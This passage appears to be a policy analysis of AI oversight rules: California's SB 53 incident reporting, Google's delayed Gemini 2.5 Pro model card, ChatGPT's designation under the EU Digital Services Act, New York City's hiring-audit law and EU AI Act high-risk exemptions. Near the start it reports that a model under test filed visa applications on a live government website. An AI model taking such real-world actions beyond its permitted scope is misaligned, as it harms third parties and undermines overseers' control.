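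The proposal could also hurt smaller rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the cost of monitoring might create a "moat" around established firms, though he also thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The objection is weaker if the new duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as SB 53's heavier duties do now.

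OpenAI asked for the change with about ten days left in the legislative session, and legislators do not appear to have passed it. In September, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the policy group GovAI, proposed a broader change. It would make near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and would require independent investigations of serious cases.

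In October, a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, after Anthropic reported that a model under test had filed visa applications on a live government website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would override state incident-reporting laws, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

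| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on incidents in internal testing |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's incident reports | In force since January 2026 | Reportable only if they fit one of the four categories |
| OpenAI's changes to SB 53 | Proposed; apparently not enacted | Developers would have to monitor for break-ins at third parties |
| GovAI's recommendations | Proposed | Near misses would also be reportable |
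| White House task force's demand | Announced in October; apparently no new statute behind it | Developers should disclose incidents immediately |
| Federal agencies' incident practices | Published in October; voluntary | Guidance on preparing for incidents and responding to them |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed; apparently not enacted | Federal rules would replace the states' reporting duties |

For now, companies decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November.

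### Google's experimental release

Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and made it available to developers and to paying subscribers of its Gemini app. Four days later it began offering the model to free users. Google called the release "experimental" and did not publish a model card at the time, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety testing. It published a six-page card on 16 April and a longer version on 28 April. Google declared the model generally available on 17 June.

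Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, explained the delay to TechCrunch in early April. She said Google used experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way and get feedback, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. She added that Google had already tested the model for safety. By then, anyone with a Google account could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the release was not very limited.

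In an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and 15 other companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories wanted Google to define deployment as when the public can use a model, and to publish safety evaluations on a set schedule. Google told TIME that it was honoring the commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

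The critics had the better argument about whether Google had deployed the model, but the commitments are vaguer about what Google had to publish. The companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model. They also promised to "provide public transparency" on how they carried out their safety commitments, with exceptions for sensitive information, and to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments took part in assessing risks. The text doesn't define deployment, mention model cards, or set a deadline for publication.

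Google may therefore have kept to the letter of the commitments, even though it deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the card in April. It is harder to argue that it kept to their purpose, because safety information is most useful when people start using a model, and three weeks is a long time in a market where companies replace their models every few months. Google had also made a more specific promise to the White House in 2023, to publish reports for all significant new "public releases". That wording fits an experimental release open to everyone, although it doesn't set a deadline either.

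Nobody had the power to decide who was right, because the commitments are voluntary and the British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, did not create a body to interpret them. The dispute ended without a ruling, and the model stayed available throughout. Google published a model card and a separate safety report for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, while it was still in preview. Pistillo was citing both documents by December 2025.

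### Whether newer definitions would settle the Gemini case

SB 53 didn't apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro because the law came into force nine months after the model's release. If it had applied, and if Google had used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, the company would have had to publish a transparency report by the time it deployed the model, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators, which is much of what the parliamentarians wanted.

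Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. That definition would cover Gemini's release, but the law makes an exception if the "primary purpose" of giving others access is to develop or evaluate the model. Google said it made experimental releases to get feedback and improve the model, so it could have tried to use the exception.

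I would not expect this argument to succeed for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google was promoting the experimental model as its most intelligent and had included it in a paid subscription, which looks more like selling a product than running a test. A smaller release would be harder to classify. If Harrow gave its model Tern to 50,000 volunteers for free and studied their conversations, it could plausibly say that evaluation was the main purpose, and the volunteers would be using a model with no published safety report.

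The EU's definition is stricter. It has no exception for releases meant to gather feedback, and it covers free supply as long as the activity is commercial. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is placed on the market when a provider first offers it through a programming interface or a chatbot. Google would therefore have placed Gemini 2.5 Pro on the market as soon as customers in the EU could use it, even if it called the model experimental.

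Although the EU rules would settle when Google's duties began, they would not have guaranteed the parliamentarians the public model card they wanted. The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for the AI Office and to share some of it with companies that build on the model. Signatories of the code of practice also give the AI Office a safety report around the time of release, but they have to publish a summary only if that is necessary to deal with systemic risk.

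An early release date can even help a company, because the Act gives models released before 2 August 2025 extra time to comply (Clifford Chance, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro qualifies whether the relevant date is March or June. But if Harrow had offered a model as an experiment in July 2025 and declared it generally available that September, it would have wanted the experiment to count as a release, because that would have given it two more years to comply.

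## ChatGPT and the EU's user-number threshold

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million in the Digital Services Act (DSA). Nobody seems to have disputed OpenAI's number, but the European Commission took more than ten months to act on it. The Commission also had to decide whether a chatbot that sometimes searches the web is a search engine.

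### How a service becomes "very large"

The DSA places extra duties on very large online platforms and very large online search engines. A service qualifies when it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and the Commission designates it. The duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company, according to the text of Article 33 in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*.

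Even a search engine with 100 million users has no extra duties until the Commission designates it, and Article 33 sets no deadline for that decision, so a delay postpones the duties. Under the AI Act's compute threshold, a delay keeps the duties in force, because they apply while the Commission considers the provider's objections.

Platforms and search engines must publish their average user numbers every six months. The Commission can base a designation on those figures or on other information. If it uses other information, it must give the company 10 working days to respond. A company can't avoid designation by withholding its numbers. If a service stays below the threshold for a whole year, the Commission must end the designation.

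### The user numbers

OpenAI's published figures cover only ChatGPT's search features, not everyone who chats with it. They rose more than sixteenfold in about two years:

| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.2 |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
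| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

The first two figures are from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the most recent is from OpenAI's page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The first figure above the threshold was public by 21 October 2025, according to Travel Tomorrow.

A six-month average understates the current number of users when a service is growing this fast. Use had almost quadrupled by the period that ended in March 2025, so the service probably already had more than 45 million users that month. The public didn't learn that it had passed the threshold until October. The delay didn't breach the law, which uses the average, but it shows that a service can be well past the threshold before anyone outside the company knows.

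The Commission publishes companies' user figures without endorsing their counting methods, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The method hardly matters in this case, because OpenAI would have had to overcount its users by a factor of almost three for the true number in September 2025 to be below the threshold. OpenAI also had little reason to exaggerate a figure that would bring it more duties.

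### Whether a chatbot is a search engine

The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format", according to Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*. Roughly, an intermediary service carries or stores information from other people.

The phrase "in any format" supports the view that ChatGPT qualifies. Someone who types a question and gets a paragraph with links has obtained information from the web, even if the page looks nothing like a traditional list of results. *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, February 2026) argues that the Commission should read the definition this way, based on what the service does for its users.

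The legal scholar Joan Barata was more doubtful, arguing in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA* that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. He wanted to distinguish tools that help people search from tools that deliver elaborate answers, even if those answers started with a search. This distinction is hard to maintain now that Google puts AI-written summaries in its search results. If giving elaborate answers took a service outside the definition, part of Google Search would be outside it too.

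Barata's objection is much stronger for answers that involve no web search. When ChatGPT explains algebra from what it learned in training, it composes the explanation itself, so ChatGPT is hard to describe as an intermediary for somebody else's information.

ChatGPT could also count as an online platform, a service such as Reddit that stores its users' content and makes it public at their request. Most ChatGPT conversations are private, so they don't fit this definition. Custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users can set up and publish for others, fit it better. But the DSA excludes features that are minor and purely ancillary to another service. OpenAI also does not appear to publish how many people in the EU use custom GPTs.

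On a strict reading, ChatGPT is a search engine when it searches the web and perhaps a platform when it hosts custom GPTs, but much of what people use it for falls into neither category.

OpenAI does not appear to have argued in public that ChatGPT search falls outside the definition. Such an argument would have been awkward, because its transparency reports had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was less definite, saying that large language models might be covered but that officials had to analyze this on a "case-by-case basis", GDN Online reported.

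### The designation and its scope

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to enter the Act's strictest tier. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can respond to users' queries, including by searching the web (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*).

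OpenAI said it was preparing to meet the additional requirements, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). The company does not appear to have challenged the decision in court, and the usual deadline for doing so would have passed in November.

The Commission has not clearly said how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Before the decision, Joris van Hoboken, a law professor in Brussels, described two options, according to a summary by PYMNTS. The Commission could designate only the search function, or it could designate all of the chatbot's functions, which would be much harder for OpenAI to comply with. It named only "ChatGPT", and Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* concluded that either reading was still possible.

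Earlier designations support the narrow reading. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging. In January 2026 it designated WhatsApp because of Channels, a broadcasting feature with 51.7 million monthly users. But private messages on WhatsApp are clearly separate from public channels, whereas a single ChatGPT conversation can include answers with and without a web search, and the chatbot often determines automatically whether to search.

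Suppose a teenager talks to ChatGPT about self-harm every night for a month and none of the replies involves a web search. The DSA's risk assessments have to cover harm to minors and to mental health, so legislators were worried about this kind of case. On the narrow reading, however, OpenAI could leave these conversations out of its assessment.

Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function might count as one of the "related systems" whose risks companies must assess along with those of a designated service. The argument is convincing for the language model, which also writes the answers that come from web searches, but weaker for the teenager's conversations, where the harm has nothing to do with search. The Commission can at least investigate before it decides whether the chat function counts, because its new powers extend to related systems.

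### What OpenAI did not have to do in the meantime

The Commission designated ChatGPT 314 days after the 120.4 million figure became public. It had designated the first group of 19 platforms and search engines in April 2023, 67 days after their deadline for publishing user numbers.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wrote on 2 February 2026 that the Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter of the year, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026). The decision came five months after that quarter ended. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, so in early December 2026 the extra duties do not yet apply. They will begin more than 14 months after the figure appeared.

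| Extra duty | What OpenAI would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess risks such as illegal content and harm to minors or elections, every year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them |
| Risk reduction | Take reasonable and effective measures against the risks it found |
| Independent audit | Pay an outside organization to check its compliance every year |
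| Data access | Give approved researchers data for studying these risks |
| Advertising repository | Publish a record of its ads, including who placed them and whom they targeted |
| Crisis response | Take measures if the Commission required them during a serious threat to public security or health |

The DSA's general duties did apply, so OpenAI had to, for example, give people a way to report illegal content and publish transparency reports. But the Commission did not supervise ChatGPT directly and could not use the DSA to fine OpenAI up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for neglecting the extra duties.

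The gap mattered most for advertising. OpenAI began showing ads to some European users in August 2026, weeks before the designation. If the extra duties had already applied, OpenAI would have needed a public repository of its ads from the start, and it might have had to assess the risks of the ads before launching them.

Competitors were already under the stricter rules. Microsoft's search engine Bing had been subject to them since 2023, and its 119 million declared monthly users were about as many as ChatGPT search had in late 2025. In January 2026 the Commission opened a DSA investigation into Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X. It could do so because X was already a designated platform, whereas ChatGPT was a separate product that the Commission had not yet classified.

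Researchers' access to data also differed. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using its right to data from Google to study whether AI summaries take readers away from news sites. It could not have demanded the same data about ChatGPT.

These duties produce results slowly, so the public probably lost less than 14 months of effective oversight. The Commission fined the shopping site Temu in May 2026, two years after designating it. PPC Land reported that Germany's regulator had received eight applications for researcher access by the end of 2025, and that the applicants withdrew six. Even so, the delay postponed the first risk assessment and audit, which outsiders would need to judge how OpenAI manages these risks.

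The Commission could have designated ChatGPT's search function alone in late 2025, when the user number was public and OpenAI already accepted the general rules for search engines. It designated only part of WhatsApp. The Commission had reasons to be careful, since no chatbot had been through this process before and both Zalando and Amazon had gone to court over their designations. Waiting might have been worthwhile if it had used the time to settle how far the designation extends, but it left that open.

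### When a company cannot separate its users

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock and also lets other companies sell through its site. Only the second activity makes it an online platform under the DSA. The Commission designated it in April 2023 based on more than 83 million monthly users. Zalando argued that only about 30 million of them counted, which would have put it below the threshold.

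The EU's General Court ruled against Zalando in September 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025). The judges agreed that Zalando's own sales were not a platform. But seeing another seller's product information is enough to make a customer a platform user, and Zalando could not tell which customers had seen it. Some product pages offered the same item from both Zalando and outside sellers, and didn't identify the seller until the customer chose a size. The court held that the Commission could therefore treat all 83 million customers as users of the platform.

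Zalando had based its estimate of 30 million users on the value of outside sellers' sales. This was a poor method because it missed everyone who looked at an outside seller's products and bought nothing.

Zalando appealed in November 2025, and the EU's highest court does not appear to have ruled yet. The appeal concerns the definition used to count users and who has to prove the number (Brandstätter, 2025, *Zalando to argue EU court used ‘flawed definition’ in DSA ruling*). For now, other services that mix regulated and unregulated functions have to assume that poor records will count against them. Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation* suggested that such companies might want to revisit how they count users.

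The Commission didn't need this presumption for ChatGPT, because the search users alone were well over 45 million. It matters more for smaller chatbots. Suppose the fictional company Harrow has a chatbot with 60 million monthly users in the EU and says that 20 million of them use its web search. If Harrow logs which conversations include a search, it can prove the lower number and stay out of the top tier. If it doesn't, the Commission could count all 60 million. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a developer benefits when nobody can reconstruct how much compute it used.

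The ruling leaves open whether OpenAI's duties cover chat without search. If anything, it gives OpenAI an argument that they don't, because the court kept Zalando's own sales outside the definition of a platform even though they shared a website with the regulated part. The presumption concerned how to count people and did not extend regulation to other activities.

Good records can also keep a very popular chatbot out of the top tier. If Harrow had 200 million users and could show that only 40 million of them used search, it would be below the threshold, however risky the other conversations were. This will probably become rarer as chatbots search the web more often without being asked, since a single search makes someone a search user for that month.

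## New York City's hiring law and employers who classify themselves

OpenAI had to publish the user numbers that put ChatGPT over the EU's threshold. New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates hiring software, requires an employer to publish information only if its software is covered, and in practice the employer decides whether it is. The city has enforced the law since July 2023, but nobody outside the companies knows how many employers it covers.

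### What counts as an automated decision

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias before using it and every year after that. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and, at least 10 business days before using the tool, notify candidates who live in the city. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces these duties, which fall on the employer even if it bought the software from someone else, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

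The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, then divides it by the share for the highest-scoring group:

impact ratio = group's scoring rate ÷ highest group's scoring rate

If 56 percent of men and 44 percent of women score above the median, the ratio for women is 0.79. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to meet it. Under this law, an employer whose tool falls short may keep using it but has to publish the ratio.

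The statute, as New York City publishes it, covers software whose scores, classifications or recommendations "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". DCWP adopted a narrower test in April 2023. Under New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York*, a tool counts only if the employer does one of three things with its output:

- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
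- uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment

A score that a recruiter consults for every applicant and weighs as heavily as anything else "substantially assists" the recruiter in the ordinary sense of the words, but not under the city's rule. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022) objected that an earlier draft of the rule was narrower than the statute. The statute's own exclusion supports that objection, because it covers tools that don't even "support" decisions and don't materially affect people, such as a junk email filter.

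DCWP could reply that "substantially" has no obvious cutoff and that employers needed a test they could apply. Employers can apply the three-part test, but nobody else can, because only the employer knows how much weight it gives a score.

Employers have other ways to stay outside the law. The rule covers software only if a computer at least partly determines which inputs matter and how much. A keyword filter is probably exempt if a recruiter chose the keywords and weights by hand. Software that searches for people who haven't applied for a specific job is also exempt.

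### The same software in two firms

Suppose two insurance companies in Manhattan, Ashby and Colwell, license the same program for ranking CVs. Each receives 1,000 applications for an analyst job, and the program gives every applicant a score from 0 to 100.

Ashby interviews the 50 applicants with the highest scores. It relies on the score alone, so the law covers it.

Under Colwell's policy, recruiters also rate each applicant's experience and writing from 0 to 100. Colwell averages the two ratings and the program's score, then interviews the 50 applicants with the highest averages. The program's score counts for a third, no more than either rating, so the law doesn't cover Colwell. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives a similar example, in which an employer uses AI to analyze a candidate's voice and body language but avoids coverage by also considering a couple of equally important factors.

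Colwell's recruiters may not follow its policy, though. If they are busy, they might open only the 200 applications that the program ranks highest. The program alone would then have rejected the other 800 applicants. DCWP treats screening as an employment decision, so the law would cover Colwell after all.

Even if the recruiters rate everyone, equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Recruiters often give most people similar ratings. Suppose the program's scores have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread around the average) of 20 points, while each of the recruiters' ratings has one of only 4. If the three numbers are unrelated, the program's share of the variation in the averages is:

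20² ÷ (20² + 4² + 4²) = 400 ÷ 432 ≈ 93 percent

The program would largely determine who gets an interview, although it officially counts for a third. The rule doesn't specify whether "weighted" refers to the official weight or the actual influence. Colwell would presumably choose the official weight and might never calculate the actual influence.

An applicant to both firms fills in similar forms and gets similar rejection emails. Even someone who recognized the program from the application website wouldn't know what the recruiters did with the score. To find out, an investigator would need the scores, the recruiters' ratings, the list of people interviewed and probably a record of which applications anyone opened. Colwell has no duty to publish any of these.

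If Ashby ignored the law and published nothing, outsiders couldn't tell it apart from Colwell. Its applicants would also struggle to file a complaint. DCWP asks for the name and type of the tool and an explanation of the suspected violation, but applicants would normally learn about the tool from the notice or audit that Ashby hadn't provided.

### What a missing audit can mean

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports on a search for the documents that the law requires. In late 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers and their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers had drawn the employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the top internship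 providers. After the search, they checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any errors.

| Employers | Number searched | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without such jobs at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These numbers are low, given how common hiring software is, but they don't show how many employers broke the law. If the law covered only 20 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, and those included all 14 that posted audits, 70 percent had complied with the publication requirement. If it covered 200, only 7 percent had. The study could not determine which was closer to the truth. The law may not even have covered all 14, because a cautious employer may publish an audit that the law doesn't require. One employer posted an audit along with a long disclaimer arguing that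 its tool fell outside the law.

The researchers coined the term "null compliance", which the California working group later borrowed, for cases in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing document, and these have very different legal consequences:

| Why a search might find nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
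|---|---|
| It doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit done and withheld the results | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It sends its notices by email or post | Not by doing so |
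| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since it must post the audit conspicuously |

The third explanation could account for most of the answers employers gave the researchers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, though some of these may not have used hiring software at all. One of the other three said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply, so the law may have changed what some employers do even where it produced no published audit.

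The study's counts were probably too low. The students did not apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The employers' replies also revealed two audits the students had missed. But a job seeker would have had the same trouble finding those audits, and better searching would not have shown which of the remaining employers were exempt.

A later and much longer search had the same problem. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 separate audits, including audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap may mean that some required audits were not published, but tracking software doesn't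 always score people, and not every company that scores applicants meets the city's test.

Gerchick and colleagues also looked for repeat audits, since the law requires a new one every year. They found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other 12 cases are not necessarily violations, even though someone had already produced an audit under the law, because the employer could have stopped using the tool or started giving its score less weight. Employers that publish an audit one year don't have to explain why they published nothing the next.

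### Why employers might stay silent

An employer that breaks the law faces a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. If each day counts as one violation, the maximum is $547,500 a year, although Wright and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job posting. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit with a poor impact ratio could help the plaintiffs. Lawyers may therefore advise an employer that withholding the audit is safer.

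There is some evidence that employers do this. In a companion study that Wright and colleagues cite, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Another employer took down an audit that had shown impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

The published results are weaker evidence that employers hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers had done so. But Gerchick and colleagues collected more audits and found that 53 percent included at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a single audit contains many ratios. Still, many employers evidently published results that a plaintiff's lawyer could use.

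An employer can avoid publishing an audit more safely by deciding that the law doesn't cover its tool than by admitting that it does and hiding the audit, which is clearly illegal. If the employer decides that its recruiters treat the score as "one input among several", it has a defense, even if they rarely disagree with the software. The employer may sincerely believe that recruiters use the score this way, since few managers know how much a score influences their staff.

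### How the city looked for violations

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, a consultancy that conducts such audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper reports the same numbers.

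The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations where DCWP had found one, although nobody had fully investigated the 17. DCWP had a formal workbook for these reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but the staff found that it used neither in making its determinations.

DCWP took the 32 companies from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all of them had already published audits. An employer like Colwell, or an Ashby that ignored the law, could not have been in the sample. Even a perfect review of the 32 would therefore not have shown whether other employers had classified themselves correctly.

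DCWP relied on complaints to find the other employers, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's phone line for public services, to report problems with hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of these calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Most of the test calls weren't recorded as complaints about hiring tools, and DCWP had not investigated why so few people complained.

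Better call routing would help only the few applicants who know enough to call. Most of the people the law is meant to protect probably never learn that software rejected them.

### The city's reply and the changes in 2026

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and another in part. Timko and Schmidt report that the department promised clearer instructions for complaints, better staff training and records, technical help from the city's technology office, and checks on whether employers repeat their audits each year. It also agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools, which could be a good way to find out whether a company like Colwell follows its own policy.

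However, DCWP declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had identified. It may therefore use the new interviews mostly with employers that have published an audit or drawn a complaint.

DCWP's statement about the lack of evidence is probably accurate but not reassuring. An employer that wrongly decides it is exempt publishes no audit and sends no notice, so applicants don't know they have anything to complain about. DCWP then receives no complaints, just as it would if every employer that published nothing were exempt. Publication depends on the employer's decision about whether it is exempt, and employers don't have to publish that decision, so DCWP lacks the evidence it would need to check it.

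Sources disagree about whether DCWP could collect the evidence itself. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement but that DCWP rarely used it, and they searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that might be using hiring tools. If the Comptroller's staff are right, DCWP could ask a sample of large employers which programs they use and how their recruiters use the scores. That would cost far less than investigating every employer in the city and would give the first real estimate of how many employers the law covers.

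The department has more capacity to do this than it had during the period the Comptroller reviewed. Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani expanded the department's budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new research and analytics division is meant to support complex investigations and that algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in a speech around the start of October, Levine emphasized enforcing existing laws on AI.

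New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment decision tools and other algorithmic tools affect employees. As of early December 2026, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does not appear to have announced a case against an employer for wrongly treating its tool as exempt.

Wright and colleagues would remove most of the employer's discretion. They suggest covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it, and requiring employers to file their audits in a common public database. The law would then cover both Ashby and Colwell, and an investigator would only have to show that each firm used the program, which a license agreement could prove. But employers would pay for audits even where the score hardly mattered. They would also lose an incentive to rely less on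 the software, and the researchers acknowledge that this incentive may be a benefit of the current rule.

The city could instead keep its test but require employers that consider themselves exempt to say so, much as the EU makes providers register any exemption they claim from high-risk status. If Colwell had to submit a short filing that named the program and the weight given to its score, DCWP would know that Colwell used the program and could ask to see the scores and the list of people Colwell interviewed. The filing would not prove that the recruiters followed the policy.

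## The EU's high-risk category and its public register

New York's employers can decide they are exempt without telling anyone, but under the EU's AI Act, a company that exempts its hiring software from the high-risk rules must record this in a mostly public EU database. The European Commission tried to abolish this duty in November 2025, before any company had to comply with it. Legislators kept the duty but removed two pieces of required information that would have helped outsiders check a company's claim.

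### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways for an AI system to qualify as high-risk. The first covers AI that is a product an outside body must assess before sale, such as a lift or a medical device, or that serves as a safety component of such a product. Providers cannot exempt themselves under this route.

The second route is Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and migration. The list is exhaustive, so a system with a risky use that isn't on it stays outside this route unless the Commission adds that use.

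For most listed uses, a system's classification depends on the purpose its provider states in manuals, advertising and technical documents. Having a human make the decision doesn't take a system off the list, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). So, unlike in New York, a program sold to rank applicants is covered no matter how much weight its customers give the score.

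The European Commission warns that if a provider advertises a tool for choosing between job applicants, forbidding that use in the terms of service won't keep the tool out of the high-risk category. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants may itself take on the provider's duties, because it has changed the chatbot's purpose.

### The four grounds for an exemption

A provider whose system is on the list can exempt it on any one of four grounds:

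| Ground | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | The system can't score documents or label them "useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | It can't produce a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | A person must properly review the case before changing the decision |
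| Preparatory task | Showing a benefits official the relevant laws | It can't recommend a decision on the case |

None of these grounds applies if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it doesn't have to involve a judgment about them.

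Profiling rules out the exemption even when the people profiled aren't the ones the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses an AI system to check its recruiters' decisions for departures from past patterns. The system could qualify for the exemption under the third ground, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

The European Commission and the compliance company Secure Privacy differ on whether a provider whose system meets one of the grounds for exemption must also show that it poses no significant risk. The Commission says that providers don't have to assess the risk separately, and that a system can be exempt even if some risk remains. Secure Privacy says that providers must show both. The Commission's reading is easier to apply. But the Commission also insists that providers read the grounds narrowly and that an exempt system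 must not materially influence the decision, so the two readings will often lead to the same result.

### From reading CVs to ranking candidates

Suppose an invented company called Pell sells software that copies each applicant's employers, dates and degrees into a database. Pell then adds features until the software ranks the applicants. The draft guidelines and their examples suggest these classifications:

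| What the software does | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copies facts from CVs into a database | Exempt | It organizes information without judging it |
| Sorts degrees into standard categories | Exempt | The categories carry no evaluative weight |
| Finds applicants who meet a recruiter's criteria | Unclear | The Commission's examples point both ways |
| Infers skills that applicants did not mention | Probably high-risk | It probably profiles them |
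| Scores applicants against the job description and ranks them | High-risk | It evaluates and profiles them |

Copying and ranking features are easy to classify. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, exempts a tool that organizes information from CVs but classifies a matching and ranking tool as high-risk, even though recruiters can override its rankings. Pell can't avoid the high-risk classification by selling the two features as separate modules. If the modules are meant to work together in hiring, the Commission assesses them as one system.

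Even for the exempt tool, the Commission seems unsure which ground for exemption applies. It describes the tool's work as a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. This may be a slip, and both grounds can apply to the same tool, but Pell would have to state a ground when it registered.

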